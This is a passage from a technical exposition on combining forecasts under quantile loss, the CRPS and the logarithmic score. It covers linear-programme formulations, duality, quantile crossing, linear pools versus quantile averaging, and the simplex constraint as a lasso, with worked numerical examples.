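where d_t is again the difference between the two forecasts and b_t the break-even weight. Squared loss led to the weighted mean of the b_t. Here a small increase in w adds ½|d_t| for every break-even weight below w and subtracts ½|d_t| for every one above it, so the loss is lowest when the two sides balance. The best w is therefore the weighted median of the break-even weights, with the absolute differences |d_t| as weights. To find it, the analyst sorts the b_t and adds up the |d_t| in that order until the total reaches half. If the result lies outside the range from 0 to 1, the nearer end is best.

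In the running example every |d_t| is 5, so half the total is 10. The sum reaches exactly 10 at 0.4, so every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally good.

In the fifth period, A is exactly right, so the break-even weight is 1. If B is off by 1, the period has weight 1 and the best w is 0.6. If B is off by 25, the period's weight of 25 exceeds the other four periods' total of 20, and the best w is 1, so B gets no weight. Squared loss would give w = 0.93 in this second case. Weighting by absolute differences gives a single period of wide disagreement less influence than weighting by squared differences does, but a period with more than half the total weight still determines the best w by itself.

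This calculation is older than least squares. In the mid-eighteenth century Roger Boscovich estimated how far the earth is flattened at the poles, using measurements of the length of one degree of latitude at five places between Quito and Lapland. Koenker recounts that Boscovich chose the line with the smallest sum of absolute errors among those whose errors sum to zero. Such a line passes through the point of averages, so only its slope is unknown. Pierre-Simon Laplace later described the answer as a weighted median of the slopes from that point to each observation, with the horizontal distances as weights. The break-even weight, (y_t − f_2t)/(f_1t − f_2t), is the same kind of slope, with the difference between the forecasts as the horizontal distance.

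For other values of τ the best w is a weighted quantile of the b_t, though usually not the τ-quantile. Let D_1 be the sum of |d_t| over the periods in which the first forecaster was higher, and D_2 the sum over the periods in which the second was higher. The level is then

(τD_1 + (1 − τ)D_2) / (D_1 + D_2).

If the first forecaster is always higher, the level equals τ. In the running data D_1 is 5 and D_2 is 15, so the level is 0.3 at τ = 0.9 and 0.7 at τ = 0.1. The corresponding quantiles of the four break-even weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The level stays between 0.25 and 0.75 for any τ, and 0.4 and 0.6 are the only possible answers.

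### Splitting each error into two parts

With three or more forecasters the analyst can no longer sort break-even weights along a segment. A linear programme does the job for any number. The idea is to write each combined error as the difference between two non-negative variables, u_t − v_t, where u_t is the amount by which the forecast was too low and v_t the amount by which it was too high. The problem becomes

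minimise τ Σ_t u_t + (1 − τ) Σ_t v_t

subject to

- Σ_i w_i f_it + u_t − v_t = y_t for every period t;
- Σ_i w_i = 1;
- w_i, u_t and v_t all non-negative.

The objective and constraints are linear. The programme has K + 2T variables and T + 1 equations, or ten variables and five equations for A and B.

The equations fix only the difference between u_t and v_t. With w = 0.4 the combined error in period 1 is 1, so u_1 = 3, v_1 = 2 and u_1 = 1, v_1 = 0 both satisfy the constraint. At τ = 0.9, the first pair adds 2.9 to the objective and the second adds 0.9. In general, if both variables are positive, subtracting the smaller, m, from each leaves the difference unchanged and lowers the objective by τm + (1 − τ)m = m. At the optimum, therefore, at least one of the two is zero, u_t and v_t are the positive and negative parts of the error, and the objective equals the quantile loss. This holds only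 because the programme minimises the objective. If it maximised the objective to find the worst weights, u_t and v_t could grow together without limit.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combining Probabilistic Load Forecasts*, derive an equivalent programme differently. They introduce one variable z_t per period and require it to be at least as large as both τr_t and (τ − 1)r_t, where r_t is the combined error. Minimising the sum of the z_t reduces each one to the larger of these two values. To guarantee this, they first require one of the two inequalities to hold with equality, which is a nonlinear condition, and then prove by contradiction that they can drop it. Since z_t = τu_t + (1 − τ)v_t, the gaps in the two inequalities are v_t and u_t, and the dropped condition is u_t v_t = 0.

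### Where the programme comes from

The same device solves quantile regression, in which the forecasts are ordinary explanatory variables and the coefficients can take any value. In 1888 Francis Edgeworth proposed choosing both the slope and the constant to minimise the sum of absolute errors. According to Koenker, the proposal was largely neglected until the 1950s, when researchers recognised the problem as a linear programme. In an early economic application, Arrow and Hoffenberg (1959) restricted the signs of the coefficients because they were estimating how much each industry uses of other industries' products, which cannot be negative. *Regression Quantiles* (Koenker and Bassett, 1978) extended the method from the median to every quantile level.

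Ordinary quantile regression need not return weights on the simplex. *Forecasting With Factor-Augmented Quantile Autoregressions* (2020) notes that an unrestricted regression of outcomes on forecasts would minimise the criterion, but that the resulting combination weights may violate the constraints. Adding these constraints to the linear programme takes one more equation and K sign restrictions.

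Lu and Su (2015), in *Jackknife model averaging for quantile regressions*, apply the weight problem to model averaging. The forecasters are quantile regressions with different explanatory variables, all fitted to the same data. As with squared loss, the fitted errors would favour the largest model, so Lu and Su use leave-one-out errors, as Hansen and Racine did for least squares. In Lu and Su's simulations, the gains over other methods are largest at extreme quantiles.

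Later papers keep this structure and change the forecasters or the criterion. *Jackknife Partially Linear Model Averaging for the Conditional Quantile Prediction* (2022) applies leave-one-out weights to models that are linear in only some of their variables. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Data-Driven Quantile Model Averaging with Application to Cryptocurrencies*, predict a low quantile of the next day's worst hourly return from the whole curve of today's hourly returns. They write out the programme above, with u_t and v_t, but use errors from K-fold cross-validation, which omits a block of observations at a time. Leaving out one observation at a time is too slow in large samples, because quantile regression lacks the least-squares shortcut and each omission requires refitting the model.

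Penalising model size is an alternative to leaving out data. In *Penalized Optimal Forecast Combination for Quantile Regressions*, Bao, Cai and colleagues (2023) propose a criterion that includes a version of Mallows's criterion as a special case. A Mallows-type penalty is linear in the weights, so the problem remains a linear programme.

### Why some solution lies at a vertex

A vertex of the feasible set is a feasible point that does not lie between two other feasible points. If a linear programme with non-negative variables has an optimal solution, it has one at a vertex. This programme has an optimal solution because its feasible set is not empty and the loss cannot fall below zero.

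To see why, take an optimal point that is not a vertex. From there the analyst can move a short way in some direction or its opposite without breaking a constraint. The objective is linear, so if one move raised the loss, the other would lower it, which is impossible at an optimum. The loss is therefore constant along the line. At least one variable falls in one of the two directions, and the analyst can keep going that way until some variable reaches zero. Variables that were already zero stay at zero. Each step leaves more variables at zero, so repeating it eventually leads to a vertex with the same loss.

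A vertex has at most T + 1 non-zero variables, because the T + 1 equations must determine all their values. Otherwise, these variables could change slightly and still satisfy the constraints, so the point would not be a vertex. If s forecasters have non-zero weights, at most T + 1 − s of the u_t and v_t can be non-zero. Every period with an error needs a non-zero u_t or v_t, so at most T + 1 − s periods can have an error. The combined forecast therefore equals the outcome exactly in at least s − 1 periods.

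At a vertex where A and B both have positive weight, the combined forecast must equal the outcome in at least one period. At w = 0.4 it equals the outcome of 12 in period 2, and at w = 0.6 it equals the outcome of 11 in period 3. Equal weights are also optimal at τ = 0.5, but they match no outcome, so they are not a vertex.

Ordinary quantile regression has the same property, but with a different number of exact fits. Koenker and D'Orey (1985), in *Computing Regression Quantiles*, describe the set of solutions for p coefficients as a polytope, a body with flat sides, whose corners each fit p observations exactly. Knight (2008), in *Asymptotics of the regression quantile basic solution under misspecification*, adds that under mild conditions the fit passes through exactly p observations. On the simplex, each zero weight removes one exact fit, and the requirement that the weights sum to one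 removes another.

The count also limits how many forecasters a vertex can use. In a survey with 23 forecasters and 20 past quarters, like that of Diebold and Shin, at most 21 could have positive weight, and a vertex that used 21 would reproduce every past outcome exactly. That fit would be little evidence of the combination's accuracy in the next quarter.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues combined thirteen models of electricity demand in New England, choosing the weights from a year of hourly data. For the region's total demand they solved one programme for each of nine quantile levels, and the weights they list have between four and seven active models. A vertex with that many active models has to match observed demand exactly in only three to six of the 8,760 hours. The weights also jump between neighbouring levels: one model has a weight of 0.537 at the 30 per cent level, 0.264 at 40 per cent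 and zero at 50 per cent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the jumps partly to the constraints, which set many weights to zero, and partly to fitting each level separately.

Periods without an exact match influence the weights only through the forecasts and the side of the combined forecast on which the outcome falls. At τ = 0.9 and w = 0.4, the combined forecast for period 1 is 9 and the outcome is 10. If the outcome had been 100, the slopes on either side of w = 0.4 would be the same, and 0.4 would still be the best weight. Under squared loss, the break-even weight for period 1 would drop from 0.2 to −17.8, the mean of the four break-even weights would be −4, and the best permitted weight on A would fall from 0.5 to 0.

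### The dual problem and a proof of optimality

The loss at any weights the analyst tries is an upper limit on the minimum loss. A second linear programme, the dual, gives lower limits. If one of these equals the loss at the weights tried, those weights are optimal.

Choose a number a_t for each period, anywhere between τ − 1 and τ. For an error r, the product a_t r is never more than the quantile loss, because the product is linear in a_t and so is largest at one of the two ends, where it is (τ − 1)r or τr. Adding up over the periods, and writing each combined error as a weighted sum of the individual errors, gives

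training loss ≥ Σ_t a_t Σ_i w_i e_it = Σ_i w_i (Σ_t a_t e_it).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of one number per forecaster, Σ_t a_t e_it, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. That smallest number does not depend on the weights and is therefore a lower limit on the loss of every combination. The dual problem is to make the limit as high as possible:

choose a_1, …, a_T between τ − 1 and τ to maximise the smallest, over forecasters i, of Σ_t a_t e_it.

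Finding the highest lower limit on the loss is also a linear programme, which maximises a number c subject to Σ_t a_t e_it ≥ c for every forecaster i. By linear programming duality, this limit equals the minimum loss, so a set of a_t that proves optimality always exists.

At τ = 0.9 each a_t must lie between −0.1 and 0.9. Take a = (0.9, 0.7, −0.1, −0.1). The sums are

- for A: 0.9 × 4 − 0.7 × 3 − 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.2;
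- for B: −0.9 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.2.

The weight w = 0.4 is optimal because its loss is 1.2 and no combination of A and B can have a lower loss. Anyone with the error table can check this without solving either programme.

These numbers can be found from the weights. For the limits to meet, a_t r_t must equal the loss in every period, so a_t is τ where the combined error is positive and τ − 1 where it is negative. At w = 0.4 the errors are 1, 0, −1 and −2, which fixes every a_t except a_2. Both forecasters have positive weight, so their sums must be equal, and 3.3 − 3a_2 = −0.2 + 2a_2 gives a_2 = 0.7. The same steps show that w = 0.2 is not optimal. The error there is zero in period 1, and equal sums would require a_1 = 1.1, above the maximum of 0.9.

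These are the optimality conditions of the quadratic programme with a_t in place of the combined error. Unlike the combined error, a_t is bounded, so a very large error counts no more than a small one on the same side.

Software manuals usually give a slightly different dual, the one for ordinary quantile regression. In SAS's *The QUANTREG Procedure*, the variables z_t lie between 0 and 1, which amounts to z_t = a_t + 1 − τ, and the analyst maximises Σ_t y_t z_t subject to one equation per coefficient. These constraints are equations because the coefficients are unrestricted. Requiring non-negative weights turns them into the inequalities above, and requiring the weights to sum to one adds c. Koenker explains that for a single sample z_t corresponds to the rank of an observation. The value of z_t is 1 for outcomes above the fitted quantile, 0 for those below it, and in between for an outcome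 on it.

The a_t also measure how much the minimum loss would change if an outcome had been slightly different. If the outcome in period 2 had been 12.1 instead of 12, the best weight on A would be 0.42 and the minimum loss would be 1.27, an increase of 0.7 × 0.1.

The dual also lets the analyst test a new forecaster without solving the programme again. Suppose forecaster C has errors 2, −1, −1 and −2. Its loss at τ = 0.9 is 2.2, lower than A's 6.6 or B's 2.6. Weighted by the dual values, its errors sum to 0.9 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.4. This is above 1.2, so 1.2 remains the lower limit on the combined loss with C in the panel, and the best combination gives C no weight despite its lower individual loss.

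## Combining whole distributions and using other losses

The combined forecast is linear in the weights, so squared loss gives a QP and quantile loss gives an LP. When forecasters report whole probability distributions, the analyst can average them in two ways, and the programme depends on which one is used as well as on the loss.

### Many quantile levels at once

Suppose each forecaster reports quantiles at m levels, such as 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Let q_it(τ) be forecaster i's τ-quantile for period t. The training loss is now the quantile loss added up over both periods and levels. Fakoor and colleagues distinguish three ways to assign the weights, which they name after coffee grinds:

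- Coarse: each forecaster has one weight for all levels, K weights in total. The combined τ-quantile is Σ_i w_i q_it(τ).
- Medium: each forecaster has a separate weight at each level, Km in total. The weights sum to one at every level.
- Fine: the combined τ-quantile can draw on every quantile of every forecaster, so there is a weight for each forecaster, output level and input level, Km² in total. The weights sum to one for every output level.

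All three give an LP, because every combined quantile is linear in the weights. The method from the previous section still works, with a pair of variables u and v for each period and quantile level.

In the medium scheme, no constraint or loss term contains weights from more than one level, so the analyst can minimise the loss at each level separately by solving m small LPs with K weights each. The fine scheme also splits by output level, but each LP has Km weights, as if every quantile of every forecaster were a separate forecaster.

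The fine scheme can correct errors that the coarse and medium schemes cannot. If all the forecasters are overconfident, their 90 per cent quantiles may all be too low. Coarse and medium weights keep the combined 90 per cent quantile within the range of those forecasts, but fine weights can use the forecasters' 95 per cent quantiles instead.

More flexible schemes have more weights to estimate. With the thirteen electricity models and nine quantile levels of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, there are 13 weights if each model has one weight for all levels, 117 if it has a separate weight at each level, and 1,053 if each combined quantile uses every model's quantiles at all levels. Over the following year, weights on the matching quantiles alone had a lower quantile loss than weights on all the quantiles for seven of the nine load series, by up to 2.7 per cent.

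### Quantile crossing

If each quantile level has its own weights, the combined 10 per cent quantile can lie above the combined 90 per cent quantile, which is impossible for a probability distribution. This problem, called quantile crossing, occurs in the running data. Suppose the analyst has only the point forecasts of A and B and uses them at every level. The best weight on A is then 0.6 at τ = 0.1 and 0.4 at τ = 0.9. In period 2, where A forecast 15 and B forecast 10, the combined 10 per cent quantile is 13 and the combined 90 per cent quantile is 12.

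Coarse weights never cause crossing if each forecaster's own quantiles are in order, because averaging them with the same non-negative weights keeps the order. For medium weights, the analyst can forbid crossing by requiring, for every period t and every pair of neighbouring levels τ < τ′,

Σ_i w_i(τ) q_it(τ) ≤ Σ_i w_i(τ′) q_it(τ′).

These inequalities are linear, so the problem is still an LP, but they tie the levels together and it no longer splits.

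For A and B, the constraints force the two levels to share one weight. A's forecast was above B's in period 2 and below it in the other periods, so the weight on A can neither rise nor fall from one level to the other. Any shared weight from 0.4 to 0.6 minimises the total loss over both levels, which is 4.0, compared with 3.2 for separate weights.

A simpler remedy is to keep the weights unchanged and sort the crossed quantiles afterwards. In period 2 the 10 per cent quantile becomes 12 and the 90 per cent quantile becomes 13. The outcome was 12, so that period's loss falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the total from 3.2 to 2.4. No fixed weights could give the sorted forecasts, because sorting in effect swaps the two weights in period 2 only.

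Fakoor and colleagues prove that sorting never raises the total quantile loss, whatever the outcome. The quantile loss of an error r equals τr + max(−r, 0). Take two levels τ < τ′ with crossed forecasts q > q′. Swapping the forecasts does not change the sum of the two max terms, so only the linear terms matter, and the loss falls by exactly

(τ′ − τ)(q − q′).

In the example this is 0.8 × 1. Any list can be sorted by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and each swap lowers the loss. The guarantee holds if the analyst sorts after choosing the weights, but not if the analyst builds sorting into the training loss used to choose them.

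Constraints restrict the weights and so may reduce overfitting. But they prevent crossing only in the periods that the programme includes, so quantiles can still cross in a new period. Wang, Zhang and colleagues chose to sort instead, partly for this reason and partly because crossing was rare in their data.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges a whole distribution. Let F(z) be the probability that a forecast gives to outcomes at or below z. With hindsight, the ideal forecast would have been a step that rises from 0 to 1 at the outcome y. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between the forecast and this step:

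CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the forecast is a single number x, F is itself a step, the gap is 1 between x and y, and the score is the absolute error |y − x|.

The CRPS is also an integral of quantile losses. If Q(τ) is the forecast's τ-quantile,

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ (quantile loss at level τ of the error y − Q(τ)) dτ,

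with τ running from 0 to 1. For a single number x, the quantile loss averages to half of |y − x| over all levels, and doubling it gives the absolute error again. With a grid of evenly spaced levels, twice the average quantile loss approximates the CRPS.

### One score, two programmes

There are two common ways to average distributions. The linear pool averages probabilities, so that F(z) = Σ_i w_i F_i(z) for every z. Quantile averaging averages quantiles, so that Q(τ) = Σ_i w_i Q_i(τ) for every τ. On a graph of cumulative probability against the outcome, the linear pool averages the curves vertically and quantile averaging averages them horizontally.

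For the linear pool, the fact that the weights sum to one again simplifies the loss:

F(z) − 1{y ≤ z} = Σ_i w_i (F_i(z) − 1{y ≤ z}).

Each forecaster now has an error at every value of z, and the pool's error is the weighted sum of these. Squaring and integrating gives a training loss of w'Hw, where

H_ij = Σ_t ∫ (F_it(z) − 1{y_t ≤ z})(F_jt(z) − 1{y_t ≤ z}) dz.

H replaces G and is positive semidefinite for the same reason, so the problem is a convex QP with a K by K matrix. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) describes this matrix, whose diagonal holds the forecasters' own scores. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2024), in *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings*, extend the result to all kernel scores, a family that includes squared error, the Brier score and multivariate versions of the CRPS.

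When the analyst averages quantiles, the CRPS on a grid of levels is a sum of quantile losses of forecasts that are linear in the weights. This is the coarse scheme, so the problem is an LP. The CRPS therefore gives a QP or an LP, depending on how the analyst averages the distributions.

Suppose two forecasters give the point forecasts 0 and 4, the outcome is 1, and w is the weight on the first. The linear pool gives probability w to 0 and 1 − w to 4. Its cumulative probability is w between 0 and 4. The gap is therefore w from 0 to 1 and 1 − w from 1 to 4, and the score is

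w² + 3(1 − w)².

Quantile averaging gives the single number 4(1 − w), which scores |4w − 3|. Both scores are lowest at w = 0.75, where the pool scores 0.75 and the quantile average scores 0.

Over several periods, the best weight for the linear pool can differ from the best weight for quantile averaging. If the outcome in every period lies between the two point forecasts or equals one of them, the linear pool's best w is the mean of the break-even weights, weighted by the absolute differences |d_t| between the forecasts. For quantile averaging the score is the absolute error, so the best w is the weighted median from the previous section. In the running data the pool's training loss is 10w² + 10(1 − w)², which is lowest at 0.5, while quantile averaging has the same minimum loss at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Adding the fifth period, in which A is exactly right and B is off by 25, moves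 the best weight on A to 0.78 for the linear pool and 1 for quantile averaging. Squared loss on the averaged point forecasts gave 0.93.

### When each average does better

Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that under any kernel score the linear pool's score equals the weighted average of the forecasters' scores minus a measure of their disagreement. In the example the formula is

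w × 1 + (1 − w) × 3 − 4w(1 − w),

where 4 is the distance between the two forecasts. The disagreement term does not depend on the outcome, so the pool gains the same amount over the average forecaster wherever the outcome falls.

Quantile averaging gains a lot from some outcomes and nothing from others. With equal weights on 0 and 4:

| Outcome | Average of the two scores | Linear pool | Quantile average |
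|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

If the outcome lies outside the range of the forecasts, the errors have the same sign and cannot cancel.

The two averages also have different shapes. Fakoor and colleagues compare them for two normal distributions, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25 and the other with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. With equal weights, both averages have mean 2. The linear pool has two peaks, and its standard deviation is about 1.08 because it reflects the distance between the two means as well as the spread of each distribution. The quantile average is a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.375. In general, quantile averaging preserves the shape of distributions that differ only in location and scale, and it never has a larger variance than the linear pool.

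A narrower distribution is better only if outcomes fall inside its prediction intervals as often as they should. If the two means differ because one forecaster is wrong about which of two scenarios is coming, the pool's two peaks describe the uncertainty better. If the forecasters agree on the shape and each has a noisy estimate of the centre, the quantile average is the more natural choice. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise that averages the cumulative distribution functions along lines at an angle between horizontal and vertical.

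Neither the linear pool nor the quantile average is well calibrated in general. A forecaster is realistic if its average score matches the score its own distribution implies. Krüger shows that when every forecaster is realistic, the linear pool is underconfident, because disagreement widens the distribution and also improves the score. In the same case, quantile averaging is also underconfident under the CRPS, though its distribution implies no more uncertainty than the pool's. Most applications nevertheless use the linear pool, according to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026).

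One way to correct the pool's spread is to use more weights, as the fine scheme does for quantiles. Allen and colleagues combined wind speed forecasts for 82 Swiss stations from three weather models, which supplied 11, 21 and 51 simulated wind speeds for each hour. One weight per model gives a QP with a 3 by 3 matrix, and one weight per simulation gives a QP with an 83 by 83 matrix. They estimated the weights on two years of data and tested them on a third year. The pool with three weights had a CRPS 10 to 16 per cent lower than the best single model, and using one weight per simulation reduced it by a further 3 to 6 per cent.

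Each model also had a control run, which started from the best estimate of the current weather. It was typically the most accurate point forecast, but it received the least weight, perhaps because the other runs provide more information about the uncertainty. Something similar happened to Forecaster C under squared loss.

### Reading a quantile off the linear pool

Minimising quantile loss is no longer an LP if the analyst first pools the probabilities and then takes a quantile of the result, because that quantile is not linear in the weights. In the example with forecasts 0 and 4, the pool's 80 per cent quantile is 4 if w is below 0.8 and 0 otherwise. With an outcome of 1, the quantile loss is 0.6 for w below 0.8 and jumps to 0.8 at w = 0.8, so it is not convex in w.

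Retailers face this problem when they decide how much stock to hold. If an unsold unit costs 1 and a missing unit costs 4, the total cost is five times the quantile loss at τ = 4/5. In *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) pool distributions of demand and set the stock level at the pool's τ-quantile. They solve a QP to find the weights that minimise a discrete version of the CRPS. Minimising the cost itself is neither a smooth nor a convex problem, and for this they use particle swarm optimisation, which moves many trial solutions around at once and does not guarantee the best weights.

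### Asymmetric squared loss

Quantile loss and squared loss belong to one family. Gu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Model Averaging under Flexible Loss Functions*, use the loss

|τ − 1{r ≤ 0}| × |r|^p,

which multiplies |r|^p by τ for positive errors and by 1 − τ for negative ones. With p = 1 it is quantile loss. With p = 2 it is asymmetric squared loss, and at τ = 0.5 it is half the ordinary squared loss.

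The best forecast under asymmetric squared loss is the τ-expectile, the value at which τ times the expected amount by which the outcome exceeds it equals (1 − τ) times the expected amount by which the outcome falls short of it. The 0.5-expectile is the mean.

Gu and colleagues recommend p = 1 when outliers should count for less and p = 2 when large errors deserve a heavier penalty. A high τ suits cases where forecasting too low does more harm than forecasting too high, such as predicting a drug's side effects. Gu and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Tsuchiya that inferred such an asymmetry from growth forecasts for Japan, estimating τ at 0.7 for the Japanese government and 0.65 for the International Monetary Fund.

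For p = 2 the weight problem is a QP, but it needs the variables u_t and v_t of the LP:

minimise τ Σ_t u_t² + (1 − τ) Σ_t v_t²

subject to the same constraints as before. As in the LP, at least one of u_t and v_t is zero at the optimum.

As with quantile loss, the product matrix G is not enough, because the factor τ or 1 − τ on each squared error depends on the sign of the combined error. With two forecasters the best w is again a mean of the break-even weights, but each has the factor τ or 1 − τ as well as d_t². For A and B at τ = 0.9, the combined errors at the optimum are positive in periods 1 and 2 and negative in periods 3 and 4. The best weight on A is therefore

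(0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8) / 2 = 0.34.

At τ = 0.1 it is about 0.59. An analyst who knew the signs at the optimum could put the factors into the matrix and solve an ordinary K by K problem, but the signs aren't known until the problem is solved.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score uses only the probability density that each forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Let p_it be that density for forecaster i in period t. The linear pool's density at the outcome is Σ_i w_i p_it, and the problem is to

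minimise −Σ_t ln(Σ_i w_i p_it) over all weights in the unit simplex.

The negative logarithm is convex and its argument is linear in the weights, so the problem is convex. It is not a QP or an LP, because the logarithm is neither quadratic nor piecewise linear.

The simplex constraint is optional when combining point forecasts but essential when combining densities, as Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2022) explain in *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments*. Negative weights can make parts of the combined density negative. If the weights need not sum to one, larger weights always improve the score, so there is no best choice.

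The logarithmic score also penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a forecaster gave zero density to an outcome that then occurred, putting all the weight on that forecaster would make the loss infinite, however good its other forecasts were. Under the CRPS, the same mistake adds only a finite loss.

Conflitti and colleagues solve the problem with a simple update. Starting from equal weights, the analyst repeatedly replaces each weight by

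w_i × (1/T) Σ_t p_it / (Σ_l w_l p_lt).

Forecaster i's share of the combined density in period t is w_i p_it / Σ_l w_l p_lt, and the forecaster's new weight is the average of this share over all periods. The shares are non-negative and sum to one in each period, so the new weights are on the simplex.

To see why the update works, let a be the current weights and b_ti the shares they imply. The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

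ln(Σ_i w_i p_it) = ln(Σ_i b_ti × w_i p_it / b_ti) ≥ Σ_i b_ti ln(w_i p_it / b_ti).

Summed over the periods, the right-hand side is Σ_i (Σ_t b_ti) ln w_i plus a constant. On the simplex it is highest when each w_i is proportional to Σ_t b_ti, which is the update. The update therefore maximises a lower bound that equals the score at the current weights, w = a, so the score can never get worse.

Suppose the densities at two outcomes are 0.4 and 0.1 for the first forecaster and 0.1 and 0.2 for the second. With equal weights, the combined densities are 0.25 and 0.15, and the first forecaster's shares of them are 0.8 and 0.333. The update sets its weight to the average of these shares, 0.567, and repeating the update gives 0.617 and then 0.656. The best weight is 0.833, where the update leaves the weights unchanged because each forecaster's density divided by the combined density averages one.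 If a forecaster's best weight is zero, the updates shrink its weight towards zero but do not reach it in a finite number of steps.

According to *The Generalized Multiplicative Gradient Method for A Class of Convex Optimization Problems* (2022), Cover proposed the update in the 1980s, and the same problem arises in investment, where the weights are portfolio shares, and in medical imaging. Conflitti and colleagues left the update's convergence for others to analyse. Zhao (2021), in *Convergence Rate Analysis of the Multiplicative Gradient Method for PET-Type Problems*, proved that after t steps the gap to the best score is at most of the order of ln(K)/t, so the bound grows only slowly with the number of forecasters.

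Standard guarantees for gradient methods do not apply directly because they assume that the slope or curvature of the loss is bounded, and both grow without limit as the combined density approaches zero. Chu and Li (2026), in *Multiplicative Gradient Method for Log-Homogeneous Optimization*, give a single analysis of updates of this kind that covers several problems on the simplex with this difficulty.

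## The simplex constraint as a form of the lasso

Minimising a training loss over the simplex often leaves some forecasters with a weight of exactly zero. Forecaster C got no weight under squared loss or quantile loss, although C had a better record than A or B. Exact zeros are also typical of the lasso, a regression method for picking a few explanatory variables out of many. The simplex problem is a lasso with one extra equation, which requires the weights to sum to one.

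### Penalty and budget

Robert Tibshirani's lasso (1996) adds a charge for the size of the coefficients to ordinary least squares. With forecasts as the explanatory variables, the penalised form is

minimise Σ_t (y_t − Σ_i w_i f_it)² + λ Σ_i |w_i|,

where the analyst chooses λ ≥ 0. The capped form has a budget c instead of the penalty (c no longer denotes the minimum loss, as it did earlier):

minimise Σ_t (y_t − Σ_i w_i f_it)² subject to Σ_i |w_i| ≤ c.

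The penalised and capped forms have the same solutions for matching values of λ and c. Suppose w solves the penalised problem, and let c be the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Any other weights within this cap have no larger penalty, so if their squared loss were lower, w would not solve the penalised problem. Hence w also solves the capped problem. Conversely, because the problem is convex, for every positive c there is a λ at which any solution of the capped problem also solves the penalised one.

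The lasso can set weights to exactly zero because the absolute value in its penalty has a kink at zero. Moving a weight away from zero raises the penalty by λ per unit, however small the move, so the weight stays at zero if the squared loss falls more slowly than that. A penalty on squared weights barely rises near zero, so it makes weights smaller but rarely removes them.

Gaines and Zhou (2016), in *Algorithms for Fitting the Constrained Lasso*, study the lasso with linear equality and inequality constraints on the coefficients. Their examples include non-negative coefficients in vaccine design and simplex constraints in a model of brain networks.

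### A budget of one

Take any weights that sum to one. Let P be the total of the positive weights and N the total size of the negative ones. Then P − N = 1, and the absolute total is

P + N = 1 + 2N.

If weights sum to one and their absolute values sum to at most one, no weight can be negative, so the weights lie on the simplex. Conversely, weights on the simplex are nonnegative and sum to one, so their absolute values also sum to one. The simplex problem is therefore a constrained lasso with a budget of one on the sum of absolute weights, the smallest budget that the sum-to-one constraint allows.

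With two forecasters, the weights whose absolute values sum to at most one form a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the simplex is the edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With three forecasters they form an octahedron, and the simplex is one of its eight triangular faces.

A lasso budget of one does not guarantee weights on the simplex unless the weights must also sum to one. In the running data, an unconstrained regression of the outcomes on the forecasts of A and B gives weights of 0.446 and 0.515 and a squared loss of 4.42, against 5 for equal weights. These weights total 0.962, so a plain lasso with a budget of one returns them unchanged. A positive λ would reduce the total further. Reaching the simplex would require a negative λ, which rewards larger weights.

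A lasso penalty does not change the best weights when they are restricted to the simplex. The absolute values of the weights then always sum to one, so the penalty adds the same constant, λ, to every loss. Conflitti and colleagues use this fact to present their weight problem as a lasso.

Both arguments concern only the weights, so they hold for any loss. Under quantile loss, the earlier linear programme is a constrained quantile lasso with a budget of one, and adding λ Σ_i |w_i| raises its minimum by λ. The same holds for combined densities under the logarithmic score, where Diebold and colleagues point out that more regularisation requires a different kind of penalty.

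### A budget above one

Because P + N = 1 + 2N, a larger budget c also allows negative weights that total up to (c − 1)/2 in absolute value. With c = 1.6, the analyst can put a total weight of 1.3 on some forecasters and −0.3 on others, as in a 130/30 portfolio.

To keep the problem a QP or an LP, write each weight as p_i − n_i, with both parts non-negative, and require

Σ_i p_i − Σ_i n_i = 1 and Σ_i n_i ≤ (c − 1)/2.

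Making both parts positive does not improve the objective, as with u_t and v_t in the linear programme. Gaines and Zhou split the coefficients the same way for the general constrained lasso, which doubles their number. The result is a QP with 2K variables under squared loss and an LP with 2K + 2T variables under quantile loss.

Consider again the two forecasters with error variances 1 and 4 and covariance 1.2. With weight w on the first, the error variance is

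2.6w² − 5.6w + 4,

which is lowest at w = 1.077. Adding a penalty λ on the absolute weights gives the following results.

| Penalty λ | Weights | Absolute total | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.077 and −0.077 | 1.154 | 0.985 |
| 0.1 | 1.038 and −0.038 | 1.077 | 0.988 |
| 0.2 or more | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

Starting from (1, 0), each unit of weight that the analyst moves from the second forecaster to the first adds two units to the sum of the absolute weights, which raises the penalty by 2λ. The move initially lowers the variance at a rate of 2 × (1.2 − 1) = 0.4, so it reduces the penalised objective only if λ is below 0.2. Once the weights are on the simplex, raising λ further does not change them.

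The same reasoning works for any number of forecasters. Let an excluded forecaster's excess be the amount by which its value (Gw)_j in the optimality conditions exceeds the value that the active forecasters share. The simplex weights solve the penalised problem, in which weights must sum to one but may be negative, whenever λ is at least the largest excess.

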